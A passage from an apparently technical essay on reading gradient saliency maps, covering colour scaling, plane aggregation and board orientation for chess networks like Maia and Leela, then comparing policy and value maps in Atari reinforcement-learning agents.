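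The maps for a move and a win estimate can sensibly share a colour scale if both show derivatives of log-odds, rather than of a logit for one and a probability for the other. Dividing a probability's derivative by p(1 − p) gives the derivative of its log-odds, so 0.03 at a win probability of 0.54 becomes 0.12. The same conversion works for the probability of a move. The two maps then show whether a piece has more effect on the odds of the move or the odds of a win. One map may be almost blank on this scale, which would be a real finding about the network.

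Another option is to divide each map by the standard deviation of its output over a few thousand positions. If this were 3 for the logit of the top move and 0.25 for the win probability, peaks of 2.4 and 0.03 would become 0.8 and 0.12. This is useful for judging whether a square's effect is large relative to the output's usual variation. The result depends on the sample of positions, though, and part of a logit's variation may come from shifts common to all the logits, which cancel out in the log-probability.

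lczerolens' *Piece Value Estimation Using LRP* uses the pawn as a unit to compare a stronger and a weaker Leela network. LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, a different attribution method, but the code computes plain gradients of the win probability minus the loss probability. It averages them over 512 positions for each type of piece, counting only squares where such a piece stands. It then subtracts the average for the opponent's pieces from the average for the player's own, and divides by the result for pawns.

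| Piece | Stronger network | Weaker network |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knight | 1.20 | 2.87 |
| Bishop | 1.02 | 3.06 |
| Rook | 1.77 | 4.45 |
| Queen | 1.65 | 6.68 |

The weaker network comes closer to the values that beginners learn, which are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. This does not show that the stronger network undervalues queens, because these numbers come from derivatives, and losing a whole queen may change the network's output far more than its derivative predicts. After the division, we also can't tell whether the stronger network has a small derivative for queens or a large one for pawns.

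Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest, and that clipping these outliers at the 99th percentile made the maps more coherent. Without the cap, some maps came out almost entirely black. In a photograph of 300 by 300 pixels, this cap affects about 900 pixels. A chessboard has only 64 squares, so the 99th percentile falls between the two largest values. In the earlier example, with one value of 3.0 and the next at 0.3, the usual interpolation puts the cap at about 1.3, and the second square's scaled value rises only from 0.10 to 0.23. A cap at the 95th percentile would give the four strongest squares the same full colour and restore the contrast among the rest. This helps a reader see what matters besides the strongest square, but it hides how far that square stands out.

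A map can also show only absolute values, with a one-sided colour scale. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures this way for ordinary photographs, possibly because the sign of the gradient depends on context in photographs. For example, the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. For handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset, a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. Chess is more like the digits, because a 1 in a piece plane always means that the piece is present. Absolute values show where an output is sensitive, but they give a piece that helps and a piece that hurts the same colour.

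The simplest remedy is to keep absolute-maximum scaling and print the peak beside the map, for example "2.4 logits" or "0.03 win probability". A reader can then multiply by the peak to recover any value, and will notice when a map is nearly flat. The colour bar in lczerolens runs from −1 to 1 without showing the original peak, so the user has to record it before drawing.

Scaling two maps before subtracting one from the other causes a different error. To compare the maps for two classes in the same photograph, Smilkov and colleagues scaled each to run from 0 to 1 and then took the difference. This compares relative importance within each map rather than explaining the difference between the two scores. For example, two moves might have logit maps that peak at 2.4 and 0.6, with one input having a derivative of 0.6 in both. To first order, that input has no effect on the choice between the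 moves. But dividing each map by its peak changes the two derivatives to 0.25 and 1, and their difference of −0.75 would give the input's square a strong colour. Explaining why one move scores higher than another requires subtracting the maps before scaling.

### One frame or the whole video

Each map in a series can have its own scale, or all the maps can share one. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro tried both options in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), on videos of agents playing the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. They used guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass.

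Researchers who scaled each frame of a video separately found that the highlights flashed more strongly than with one scale for the whole video. The single scale made transitions smoother and kept weak frames weak, and they recommend it for recognising states that the agent has rarely visited. They also found it the most suitable method for comparing the part of their agents that estimates how good the situation is with the part that estimates the advantage of each action.

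These judgments were made by eye, but arithmetic supports the first. For example, a ball's derivative might stay at 0.3 while the map's peak rises from 0.3 to 3.0 between frames. Scaling each frame separately would then drop the ball from full colour to a tenth of it. Scaling the whole video together keeps the ball's colour constant, but a single frame with extreme values would dim the entire video.

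When every position in a chess game has its own map, the maps can likewise share one scale or be scaled separately. A shared scale makes it easier to see when the win estimate was most sensitive to the pieces, while separate scales make it easier to see which pieces it was most sensitive to in a given position. The map of a win probability fades when one side is clearly winning, so a faint map late in the game doesn't necessarily mean that the position is unlike those the network was trained on.

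### From many planes to one colour per square

Before scaling, the user has to reduce the 112 derivatives on each square to one number, and the choice of method can change a map more than the scaling does. lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps* draws the gradient of a win probability twice, once from only the plane for the knights of the side to move and once from the mean of the twelve piece planes of the current position. The piece-value notebook keeps only the derivatives of pieces that are on the board. One could also sum the absolute values of the derivatives for the twelve piece planes.

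Suppose the player to move has a knight on e4, and e5 is empty. On e4 the derivatives are 0.12 for the player's own knight, −0.10 for an opposing knight and −0.02 for the player's own queen. On e5 they are 0.05 for the player's own knight and 0.07 for the player's own queen. All other derivatives are zero.

| Method | e4 (own knight) | e5 (empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Own-knight plane only | 0.12 | 0.05 |
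| Signed mean of 12 planes | 0 | 0.01 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Occupied squares only | 0.12 | 0 |

If these were the only squares with nonzero values, the signed mean would paint the empty square dark red and leave the knight's square pale yellow. The map of occupied squares would do the reverse. Cancellation of this kind is probably common in maps of the win probability, because a good square for one player's knight is often a good square for the other's. (A signed sum gives the same picture as a signed mean, since the factor of 12 disappears in the scaling.)

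The sum of absolute values avoids the cancellation and is suited to measuring how sensitive the output is to any change on a square. But it loses the sign, and on an occupied square it includes the derivatives for eleven pieces that aren't there.

Drawing a single plane suits a question about one type of piece, such as where another knight would help. The colours are then scaled to the peak of that plane alone. If the largest derivative in the rook plane is ten times the largest in the knight plane, both still reach full colour when drawn separately, so the two pictures can't show whether rooks or knights matter more.

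A map of occupied squares is the easiest to read, because each colour belongs to a piece on the board. But like gradient times input, it leaves empty squares blank, and an empty square can decide a game, for example when it is a king's only escape.

None of these maps includes the history planes. When all eight slots are filled, a piece that hasn't moved for eight positions appears in the input eight times. Suppose its derivative is 0.02 in the current position and 0.01 in each of the seven earlier ones. The predicted drop from removing it from the whole input is 0.09, but the map shows only 0.02. A piece that has just arrived on its square has no earlier entries there, so the values shown for the two pieces aren't directly comparable. The amount of history also varies, because lczerolens by default fills the slots from the moves it has on record and leaves the rest at zero. The board in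 the TDHook tutorial has three recorded moves, so only four of the eight slots are filled.

Atari maps show that older input frames can carry information of their own. One of the Breakout agents received four frames at once. In the maps for the three earlier frames, Rosynski and colleagues saw positive values at the ball's old position and negative values around its current one. They usually drew only the map for the latest frame, because averaging all four maps would make positive and negative values cancel.

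### Board orientation when Black is to move

When Black is to move, lczerolens flips the board from top to bottom, so the first row of the map belongs to the eighth rank. The library draws the board with python-chess, a general chess package. python-chess' *SVG rendering* documents that the drawing function takes a list of squares with their colours and a separate setting for the side from which to view the board. Turning the board therefore moves the colours along with the squares and doesn't correct a map with reversed ranks.

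This caused a problem in version 0.3.3 of lczerolens. The default setting turned the board to Black's side but left the map as it was, so the value for e3 appeared on e6. An alternative setting, "heatmap", always reversed the ranks of the map and drew the board from White's side, so the result was correct only when Black was to move.

By default, the current lczerolens code reverses the ranks only when Black is to move, so the colours of a gradient map land on the right squares. The library's citation gives the current version as 0.4.0, from 2026. The instructions for version 0.2.0 had users reverse the ranks by hand when Black was to move. Anyone who still does this has to choose the "absolute" setting, or the function will reverse the ranks a second time.

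Drawing an input plane is a simple way to check the orientation, because the correct picture is known in advance. lczerolens' *Encode Boards* draws the plane for the rooks of the side to move, in a position where Black is to move and has rooks on a8 and d8. The current default colours those two squares, but the default in version 0.3.3 would colour a1, which is empty, and d1, where White has a rook.

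The colours can be wrong even when the arrow is in the right place, because the library converts the network's move back to ordinary squares in a separate step. A programmer also recommended a separate conversion step in reply to Balaz (2020), in *Input planes for neural network*, a thread on Leela's forum.

The orientation matters because Black is to move in the position that Poupart uses in both the paper and the tutorial. With the default of version 0.3.3, the value for Black's knight on d4 would appear on d5, where Black has a pawn. The TDHook tutorial installs lczerolens without fixing a version, so readers can't tell from the code alone whether the colours in its published output are on the right squares.

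## A worked chess position with both maps

Poupart tries the two maps on a position from Lichess's puzzle collection. Black is to move and can force checkmate in two moves. In the diagram, capital letters stand for White's pieces and lowercase letters for Black's, with N and n for knights.

```
8  . . . . . k . .
7  . . R . . . . .
6  . P Q . . . . .
5  . . P p . . . .
4  . . . n . P . .
3  . . b . r . . .
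2  . . . . . . P .
1  . K . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black's knight moved from f5 to d4, checking White's king on c2 and attacking the queen on c6. The king moved to b1, so Black can now win the queen with Nxc6 (knight takes on c6). Re1+, a rook move from e3 to e1 that gives check, is better because it forces mate. White can't capture the rook or block the check, so the king must go to a2, its only legal square, and the rook then mates on a1.

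The mate requires all three of Black's pieces. After the check on e1, the bishop covers a1 and b2, the knight covers c2, and the rook covers c1. Once the rook is on a1, the bishop protects it from the king and still covers b2, the knight covers b3, and the rook covers b1 and a3. The king could answer the first check by going to c2 if the knight were missing, or to b2 if the bishop were.

### Poupart's reading of the colours

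The network is maia-1900, which learned to predict the moves of players rated around 1900. The move map's target is the logit of the best legal move, which Poupart takes to be Re1+. The rook and the bishop have positive values, and White's king has a negative one. Poupart connects these values to the mating sequence, in which the rook checks, the king moves to the side, and the rook, protected by the bishop, gives mate.

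In the win probability map, Black's attacking pieces have high positive values. Black's king and pawn have negative values, which Poupart explains by calling them weak points. White's queen has a high positive value because, according to Poupart, the knight can take it.

Poupart adds that the maps have limited "predictive power" but can still give basic insights about the model. In the paper's impact statement, Poupart also warns that people can create misleading explanations if they over-interpret results without rigour or without knowing the subject well. The chess example carries some of this risk, because Poupart gives every colour a plausible chess explanation but doesn't test any of them.

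### Testing the move map

The mating sequence can't come from the map. The map has one number per square, and all 64 numbers describe the network's response to the position before anyone has moved. Nothing in them puts the check before the king's flight, or the flight before the mate. The reader supplies that order, having already seen the solution. Someone who hadn't seen it could explain the same colours by pointing out that the rook gives a check, the bishop protects the rook on e1, and the king is the target. (The bishop does protect e1, by way of d2.)

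Second derivatives would add a little, because they measure how much the effect of one piece depends on another. They might show that the bishop matters more to the move's logit when the rook is on e3, but they would still describe a combination of pieces rather than a sequence of moves.

Poupart's account of the move map leaves out the knight. If the colours reflected the mate, the knight should matter about as much as the bishop, since the king escapes if either piece is missing. Perhaps the knight's derivative was small, or perhaps it was positive and Poupart didn't think it worth mentioning.

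The knight also makes Nxc6 possible, which wins a queen and is the obvious alternative to Re1+. A chess player would want to know why the network prefers the check to the queen. A map of the Re1+ logit alone can't show this, for the reasons given in the section on computing gradients, but a map of the difference between the two logits can. The knight could well be negative on the difference map, because it makes the capture tempting. The top moves can have nearly equal scores. In a demonstration by lczerolens on another position, maia-1900's three highest scores were 10.60, 10.55 and 10.30, which makes the top move only about 4 percent more likely than the runner-up.

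Editing the board and rerunning the network would help to separate Poupart's explanations from their rivals. The user should compare the logit of Re1+ minus the logit of Nxc6 on each board, because subtracting cancels any shift common to all the logits, which may differ between boards. An edited position has no earlier moves, so the user should also fill the history planes in the same way for both boards, for example by copying each board's current position into all eight slots. Otherwise the missing history could cause a change in the logit difference.

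The rook makes the move, so its presence should raise the logit for Re1+ whether or not the network recognizes a mate. Removing the rook wouldn't show whether the network recognizes the mate, because Re1+ would become illegal and the program would discard its logit. A better test leaves the rook on e3 and changes something else to prevent the mate.

Moving the bishop from c3 to b4 tests Poupart's explanation. The bishop still protects e1, and Re1+ is still a legal check, but the king can now go to b2 and the rook would have no protection on a1. If the score of Re1+ falls sharply relative to Nxc6, the explanation gains support. If the score hardly changes, the bishop's colour on the saliency map probably reflects something simpler, such as a general tendency for players to put rooks on protected squares.

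**White's king.** The sign of a king's derivative has no fixed meaning. Every legal position has exactly one White king, so the 64 entries in its plane always add up to 1. Let k_s be the entry for square s, let F be the output of the network, and imagine a second network with the output

F′ = F + c · (Σ_s k_s − 1).

The part in brackets is zero in every legal position, so the two networks give the same output there for any value of c. But in the second network every derivative in the king's plane is larger by c. The negative value on b1 could therefore become positive without changing the network's output on any legal position. The differences between squares in that plane don't depend on c, so a sound interpretation of the king's derivatives has to compare b1 with another square.

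Placing White's king on c1 and then on g1 gives another useful comparison. Re1 is mate when the king is on c1, but only check when it is on g1, because the king can escape to f2 or h2. A network that detects the mate should give Re1 a much higher score when the king is on c1. If the two scores are similar, the network may just be predicting that people will give check.

*fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* applies this kind of test to the inside of a newer chess network, Maia-3. It examines one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, which seemed to respond to forks like the one in Poupart's position. In 250 positions where a pawn rather than a knight attacks the king and queen, switching off the head changed the move's logit by only 0.10 on average. The head therefore does not deal with forks in general, which testing knight forks alone would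 not have revealed.

### Testing the win map

Black's attackers could also have positive values simply because they are material. A network that had learned only that extra pieces help to win would give positive values to the rook, bishop and knight wherever they stood. Moving White's king to g1 tests this, because Black's pieces stay on the same squares but Re1+ no longer leads to mate. If the positive values come from the attack, the three pieces' derivatives should shrink. The comparison should use derivatives of the log-odds, so that saturation doesn't affect their sizes.

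The sign for Black's king is arbitrary, as it is for White's, but the claim that Black's king is a weak point can be tested. White's rook on c7 keeps the king off the seventh rank, and the queen is close by. One could record the win probability with Black's king on f8, g8 and h8, then move White's rook to a6, where it no longer confines the king, and record the three probabilities again. If f8 is a bad square because of the rook, its disadvantage compared with the other two should shrink.

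The negative derivative on the d5 pawn is harder to explain, because it implies that Black would be more likely to win without the pawn. Even a weak pawn is usually better than no pawn. White's queen attacks this one, but removing it would only open the queen's diagonal towards e4 and f3. Two forward passes, one with the pawn and one without, would test the prediction. If Black's win probability falls when the pawn is removed, the negative colour predicted the wrong direction or didn't come from the pawn.

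The derivative for White's queen has the same problem in reverse. It is positive, which implies that removing the queen would lower Black's chances, but Black mates in two with or without it. Even a player who overlooked the mate would rather see the queen removed than capture it with the knight, because White's rook can recapture on c6.

In both cases, Poupart's explanation compares a vulnerable piece with a safe one, but the derivative compares a piece with an empty square. To test whether the knight's ability to take the queen affects the network's output, one could move the queen from c6 to b7. The mate still works there and White has the same material, but the knight can't reach the queen. If Poupart's explanation is right, Black's win probability should be higher with the queen on c6. One can make the same comparison to first order from a map by subtracting the derivative for a White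 queen on b7 from the derivative for one on c6.

### Which planes the colours come from

The odd signs of the pawn and the queen may come from how the figure reduces each square's 112 derivatives to one colour, which the paper doesn't specify. The same choice affects the move map. According to the paper's appendix, the code for the chess example is in the project's scripts/lczerolens folder, which is where to check the method before relying on any of the colours.

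To see how the choice can change a reading, suppose that the derivative on c6 is −0.06 for a White queen, 0.09 for a Black knight, and zero for everything else. These values would make sense, since White's queen hurts Black, and Black would have a knight on c6 after winning the queen.

| What the map draws | Value on c6 | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black's knight plane | 0.09 | red |
| Mean of the twelve piece planes | 0.0025 | red |
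| Only the piece on the square | −0.06 | blue |

The queen's square would be red in two of the three maps, even though the queen lowers Black's chances. The pawn on d5 could get a negative colour for a similar reason, if the derivatives for White pieces on that square outweigh the derivative for Black's pawn.

Poupart's piece-by-piece explanations fit the map only if it shows the derivative for the piece on each square, or if that piece's derivative happens to dominate. If the figure showed only the knight plane, the red on e3 would represent the predicted effect of a knight on e3, and the map would give no information about the rook.

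### The same position with a weaker network

TDHook's tutorial runs the position through maia-1100, which was trained on weaker players' games and scores Nxc6 highest. That may well be a good forecast, since many players at this level would take a queen that looks free without searching for a mate. But the tutorial's move map and the paper's then explain different moves, so a difference between the maps wouldn't show that the networks process the position differently. The knight, for example, should stand out on a map for Nxc6 simply because it makes the capture.

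The network also puts Black's chance of winning in this position at only 0.54, although Black wins with perfect play. The value head may fail to detect the mate, or it may have learned that players at this level often miss such mates. After Nxc6, White can recapture with the rook, which leaves Black with a rook, a bishop and a pawn against a rook and four pawns. Each side then has nine pawns' worth of material by the standard piece values. White also has two connected pawns on b6 and c5, with no Black pawn to stop them. An estimate of 0.54 looks reasonable for a game that continues this way.

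Either way, maia-1100's win map shows what would slightly raise or lower an estimate of 54 percent. An estimate that low can't reflect a recognized forced win, and the mate may play little part in the map. This makes maia-1100 a useful control for the paper's figure. If its win map, drawn from the same planes as the map for maia-1900, also had red attackers, a red queen and a blue pawn, the colours wouldn't depend on a network finding the mate. The mate would then be a poor explanation for the colours in maia-1900's map as well.

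The paper doesn't give maia-1900's own probabilities for the position, and they matter for the same reason. If the network gave Black a 0.98 chance of winning, the figure would show a nearly flat map scaled to the full colour range. If it gave about 0.54, the value head's estimate may not reflect the mate either, even with Re1+ as the policy head's top move.

The tutorial's maps can't serve as that control because they show only the plane for Black's knights. The colours under the other pieces aren't evidence for or against Poupart's reading of them. Even the colour on d4, where the knight stands, shows only part of the knight's effect, because the history planes also record the knight on d4 one half-move earlier and on f5 in the two positions before that.

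Comparing maia-1100 with maia-1900 also can't isolate the effect of playing strength, because the networks have different weights throughout. Maia-3 would allow a cleaner comparison because, as Litman explains, it takes the player's rating as an input. One could change the rating from 1100 to 1900 while keeping the weights and the position fixed, then see whether the preferred move changes from Nxc6 to Re1+ and how the maps change.

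### One position and an average over many

Researchers can also average attributions over many positions to find out which inputs matter overall. Czech, Blüml and colleagues did this in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* for the value output of an AlphaZero-style network trained on more than a million games between strong human players. They had extended the usual input with planes that the network could in principle compute from it, such as one marking all of a player's pieces and one indicating whether the players have bishops on squares of opposite colours. They applied integrated gradients, with the mean of all inputs in their validation data as the baseline, and averaged the result for each plane.

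The planes for individual piece types had the largest averages, some positive and some negative. Among the new planes, the two that mark all of a player's pieces ranked highest. The preceding moves and the king's position seemed to matter little. Czech and colleagues caution that the result for the king may be misleading, because a king is always present and its position can help in one game and hurt in another.

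Their caution applies to the other planes too. With a mean baseline, a piece gets credit only for the difference between a position and the average position. Suppose each rook adds 0.1 to the value, and half of the positions have two rooks while the other half have none, so the average is one rook. The attributions are then 0.1 and −0.1, which average to zero however much rooks matter. For any linear network, attributions cancel exactly when averaged over the same positions that supply the baseline, so any nonzero average comes from nonlinear effects. A low average is therefore weak evidence that a plane doesn't matter. Averaging the absolute values would avoid the problem.

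The mean baseline has an advantage for kings. The entries of a king's plane add up to 1 in both the position and the baseline, so the arbitrary constant c from the formula above drops out of the plane's total. The piece-value estimates by lczerolens put the king close to zero, at −0.04 pawns for the stronger Leela network and 0.12 for the weaker one. A king can still matter in a particular position. In Poupart's, moving White's king from b1 to c1 turns a mate in two into a mate in one. The average therefore can't confirm or refute the colour that a saliency map gives the king on a single board.

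Czech and colleagues also tested their new planes in games between networks. The extended input gained about 97 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring roughly 64 percent against the version without it. This is better evidence of the planes' usefulness than the attributions are, because it measures their effect on play. It doesn't show how the network uses them in a given position.

For single positions, they switched to an all-zero baseline and drew the attributions both by square and by plane. One example comes from a 1971 game between Miller and Saidy, in which White resigned in a drawn position. White had a bishop against a bishop and two pawns, with the bishops on opposite colours. The standard network evaluated the position at −0.49 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1. The network with the extended input and a win-draw-lose head gave −0.23, closer to the correct value of zero.

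The attributions show that the second network's value responds to the new planes. But the value head changed too, so we can't tell from the attributions whether the planes caused the better evaluation. The improvement was also uneven across 15 drawn endgames of this type. The evaluation's average distance from zero fell from 0.45 to 0.40, and the second network was closer to zero in 8 of the 15. In five won endgames, the average size of the evaluation stayed at 0.52.

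## Maps of the policy and the value in Atari agents

Researchers compared saliency maps of two outputs for Atari video games long before Poupart did so for chess. An Atari agent receives the screen as pixels, chooses joystick actions and learns from the points it scores. The best-known comparisons date from 2015 to 2020. Their agents are now mainly of historical interest, but some of the methods are still in use, and the studies show how people read such pairs of maps.

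### Value and advantage in a driving game

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew one of the earliest pairs. Their network has shared layers that split into two streams. One stream estimates the value V(s), which is the total reward the agent can expect from screen s onward, with later rewards counting for less. The other estimates the advantage of each action. If Q(s, a) is the expected reward when the agent takes action a and then carries on as usual, the advantage is

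A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An agent that expects 10 points on average, and 10.2 if it steers left, has an advantage of 0.2 for steering left. The two maps are

|∇V(s)| and |∇A(s, a*)|,

where a* is the action with the largest advantage and the gradients are with respect to the pixels. The absolute values remove the signs.

Wang and colleagues illustrated the maps with two moments from Enduro, a driving game in which the player must avoid other cars. The value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map was faint when the road ahead was empty and bright when a car was directly in front. They explained that steering hardly matters on an empty road, while the cars on the horizon affect how many points are still to come. This reading is sensible, and it is partly supported by the faintness of the advantage map on the empty road,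 which would have been hidden if each map had been scaled to its own peak.

The advantage map has a weakness that the logit map of a chess move shares. Before adding the streams together, the network subtracts the mean advantage of the n possible actions:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (1/n) Σ_b A(s, b).

Adding the same function of the screen to every advantage therefore leaves Q unchanged but alters the map of A(s, a*). Subtracting the mean advantage before taking the gradient would fix this. Using the strict definition of advantage would not help, because if an agent always takes its best action, that action's advantage is exactly zero and its map would be blank.

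Separate streams make it easier to see what affects the choice of action. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Wang and colleagues measured the outputs of an ordinary network that estimates Q directly. Q for the best action was about 0.04 higher than for the second best on average, while the average value of a screen was about 15. A map of Q for the chosen action in such a network would probably show mostly what affects the value, and very little about why the agent prefers one action to another.

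### Blurring the screen

By 2018, gradient maps were the main way of visualizing Atari agents. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) thought these maps were generally poor. They objected that a gradient can point towards physically meaningless changes, which turn the screen into an image the game would never produce. They instead proposed a perturbation map, made by blurring one small region of the screen at a time.

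Let I be the current screen, B a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is largest at pixel (i, j) and fades smoothly to zero around it. The altered screen is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The program runs the network on both screens and computes

S_policy(i, j) = ½ Σ_a (z_a − z′_a)²

S_value(i, j) = ½ (V − V′)²,

where z_a is the logit of action a and the primes mark the outputs for the altered screen. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction. On their screens of 80 by 80 pixels, that takes 256 altered copies, whereas a gradient map takes one backward pass.

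The policy formula adds up the changes in all the logits, so it measures how much a region affects the whole policy rather than the chosen action. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. But sharpness only describes how a map looks, and the sum includes any change that all the logits share. If a blur raises all four logits in Breakout by 1, the formula gives a score of 2 even though the action probabilities don't change.

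The method also tends to produce maps that look sensible, because blurring a plain black area leaves it unchanged. The map is zero there whatever the network computes, so any highlights must fall on objects and edges. A viewer therefore learns less about the network than it seems from a map that highlights the ball and paddle on a dark background. For the same reason, the map can't show that an agent relies on there being no enemy in an empty part of the screen.

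### Where the policy and value maps differed

Greydanus and colleagues trained actor-critic agents, in which the "actor" is the policy head and the "critic" is the value head. Four image-processing layers and a 256-unit memory layer fed a single final layer, which produced both the logits and the value. Although the two heads shared all the earlier layers, their saliency maps often highlighted very different regions.

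In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. Over training, the policy map came to highlight the ball and the paddle, while the value map came to highlight the upper left corner, where the agent dug its tunnel. In one game, the value map was fairly inactive at first. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it kept doing so for the next 70 frames.

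In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens, the policy map highlighted the next target while the value map still highlighted an alien the agent had just destroyed. The value map moved to the new target only when the agent fired, which Greydanus and colleagues interpreted as anticipation of the reward.

Both patterns fit what the heads learn to do, since the policy must select the next action and the value must predict future points. However, Greydanus and colleagues chose their examples informally, by making videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames each and describing what stood out.

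Their account of Pong, a simple table tennis game, shows how easily such a description can go too far. The agent won more than 95 percent of its games against the built-in opponent, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the agent was preparing this shot, the maps highlighted little except its own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of actions that exploits a predictable opponent, and didn't need to follow the ball closely.

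However, the agent has a memory, and the blur alters only the current screen. If the memory already holds the ball's position and direction, blurring the ball for one frame may change very little, even though the agent depends on knowing where the ball is. Blurring the ball in several consecutive frames would help distinguish between these explanations. Changing how the opponent moves would test the claim about overfitting more directly.

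How people interpret a saliency map can depend on what they already know about the agent, as two studies of Enduro show. Wang and colleagues had a successful agent, and they explained the bright horizon on its map as the place where new cars appear. Greydanus and colleagues had an agent that played worse than people do. Its policy map highlighted the distant mountains, which they described as a distraction from the nearby cars. Both interpretations may be right, since the maps come from different agents and different outputs. But both groups knew how well their agent played before they decided whether its focus on the distance was a strength or a fault.

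### A planted shortcut

In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues knew in advance what the maps should show. They trained agents to copy an expert's actions and added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that indicated the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random hints. The two kinds of agent looked the same in play, but the maps clearly distinguished them in all three games, highlighting the hints for the agents that used them.

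They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 11 chose the control agent and 15 chose the agent that relied on hints. With maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the other. This is good evidence that a map can expose a crude shortcut, even to people without training, but this was an easy case because the hints occupied their own patch of the screen and had nothing to do with the game. A reading such as "the agent is aiming at this alien" is much harder to confirm, because the alien would also affect the network's output under many other explanations.

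### Guided backpropagation and the two streams

Two years later, Rosynski and colleagues returned to gradients. They compared four agents on Breakout and Seaquest, two with separate value and advantage streams and two actor-critic agents. Plain gradients were so noisy that the team considered them very poorly suited to finding faults. Guided backpropagation gave the clearest and most stable maps.

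*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation to visualize image classifiers. The method adds a step to ordinary backpropagation, setting negative derivatives to zero at each ReLU to remove the influence of units that lower the output. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is not a true gradient.

A small example shows what this can do to a map. Suppose a fish on the screen has brightness x = 1 and feeds two units, which both compute ReLU(2x). The first unit raises the output and the second lowers it by the same amount:

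F = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x).

The fish has no effect on F, and the true derivative is 2 − 2 = 0. Guided backpropagation blocks the second path and gives 2, so the fish lights up. Such a map can show that the network detects the fish, but it can't be trusted to show how much the fish changes the output. (Researchers also dispute whether guided backpropagation reflects the trained network at all, which a later section covers.)

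The value and advantage maps differed in ways that match the earlier studies. In Breakout, the advantage map put slightly more weight on the paddle, and the value map put more on the part of the wall where the ball could break through. In Seaquest, the player shoots fish, rescues divers, and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. The best agent's value map highlighted the divers the agent had collected, which bring a bonus when it surfaces with all six.

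A weaker Seaquest agent shows why a value map isn't enough to explain behavior. Its value map highlighted the oxygen bar when the oxygen was gone, but the agent had never learned to surface. An empty bar predicts the end of the game, so it helps estimate future points even if the agent does nothing about it. The same could happen in chess if a value head responds to a threat that the policy head's top move doesn't address.

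Rosynski and colleagues also looked for a link between the maps and individual actions. They expected Grad-CAM to emphasize a particular fish when the agent swam towards or away from it, but found no such pattern. Their maps could show which objects the network responded to, but not which of them determined the action.

In Breakout, the actor's gradients were invisible until Rosynski and colleagues multiplied them by 250, while the critic's did not need this scaling. The two outputs have different units, so this doesn't mean that the screen affected the actor 250 times less. If the target was a probability, a very confident policy would also produce tiny derivatives, as the section on computing gradients explains.

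### Errors that good scores had hidden

The study's most convincing results come from debugging. While developing their best agent, Rosynski and colleagues had a version that scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, about as much as a similar network without known faults, so they had no reason to suspect a problem from the score. When they mapped the streams separately, the advantage map looked normal, but the gradients of the value stream were strong and chaotic. They traced this to two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer in the value stream and a mistake in the step that merges the two streams. The finished agent scored 9,521 points.

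The formula for Q helps explain how an agent could score well despite such faults. The agent picks the action with the highest Q, and the value V(s) is the same for every action, so a faulty value stream can slow learning but does not directly affect the choice. A map of the chosen action alone could easily have failed to show the problem, which is a practical reason to draw both maps.

Rosynski and colleagues had another agent that failed to learn at all. The gradients from its output to the screen were zero. They checked one layer at a time and found that learning had stopped after the first three. They replaced the layers after those with a different kind of memory layer, and the agent began to learn.

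These findings need little interpretation. A working network's output has to depend on its input, so a gradient of zero everywhere is a fault whatever the agent's strategy. The programmers could also confirm each diagnosis by finding the mistake in the code or by fixing the network and retraining it.

Greydanus and colleagues had a similar success with Ms. Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Their maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led them to check the rewards, and they found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it. It is uncertain whether the missing penalty fully explains the maps.

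### Attention heads for the policy and the value

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott, Zoran and colleagues tried to make an agent easier to inspect by changing its design. Their agent reads the processed screen through four attention heads. Each head gives every location a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on only the weighted sum. A location with a weight near zero in all four heads contributes almost nothing to the agent's output at that step.

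To find out what the attention heads did, Mott and colleagues applied the blur method to a frame of Ms. Pac-Man, using probabilities instead of the logits that Greydanus and colleagues had used. The policy map was bright around Pac-Man and matched one of the heads. The value map matched another head, which followed possible paths further ahead in the maze. An ordinary agent without attention heads had a similar policy map, but its value map mostly highlighted the score display.

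The match suggests that the heads specialize, but the evidence is a resemblance between pictures. Switching off one head at a time and recording the changes in the policy and the value would test this directly. Mott and colleagues ran two tests of the attention weights in general. In the first, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero. This didn't harm the agent's play in four games, so the faint areas of the weight maps were not essential. In the second, they pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest screen at a place and time that never occurred in training. The agent turned towards it and fired, and when the fish didn't disappear, the agent turned back and fired again. The fish influenced the agent's actions, but the test doesn't show which head was responsible.

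*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reason to expect the two maps to differ. In agents whose actor and critic have separate layers, the two sets of layers learned to extract different kinds of information. The actor benefited from learning features that stay the same across levels of a game. It is less clear how far this applies to agents with a shared trunk, because both heads then use the same features.

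### Measuring maps over the course of training

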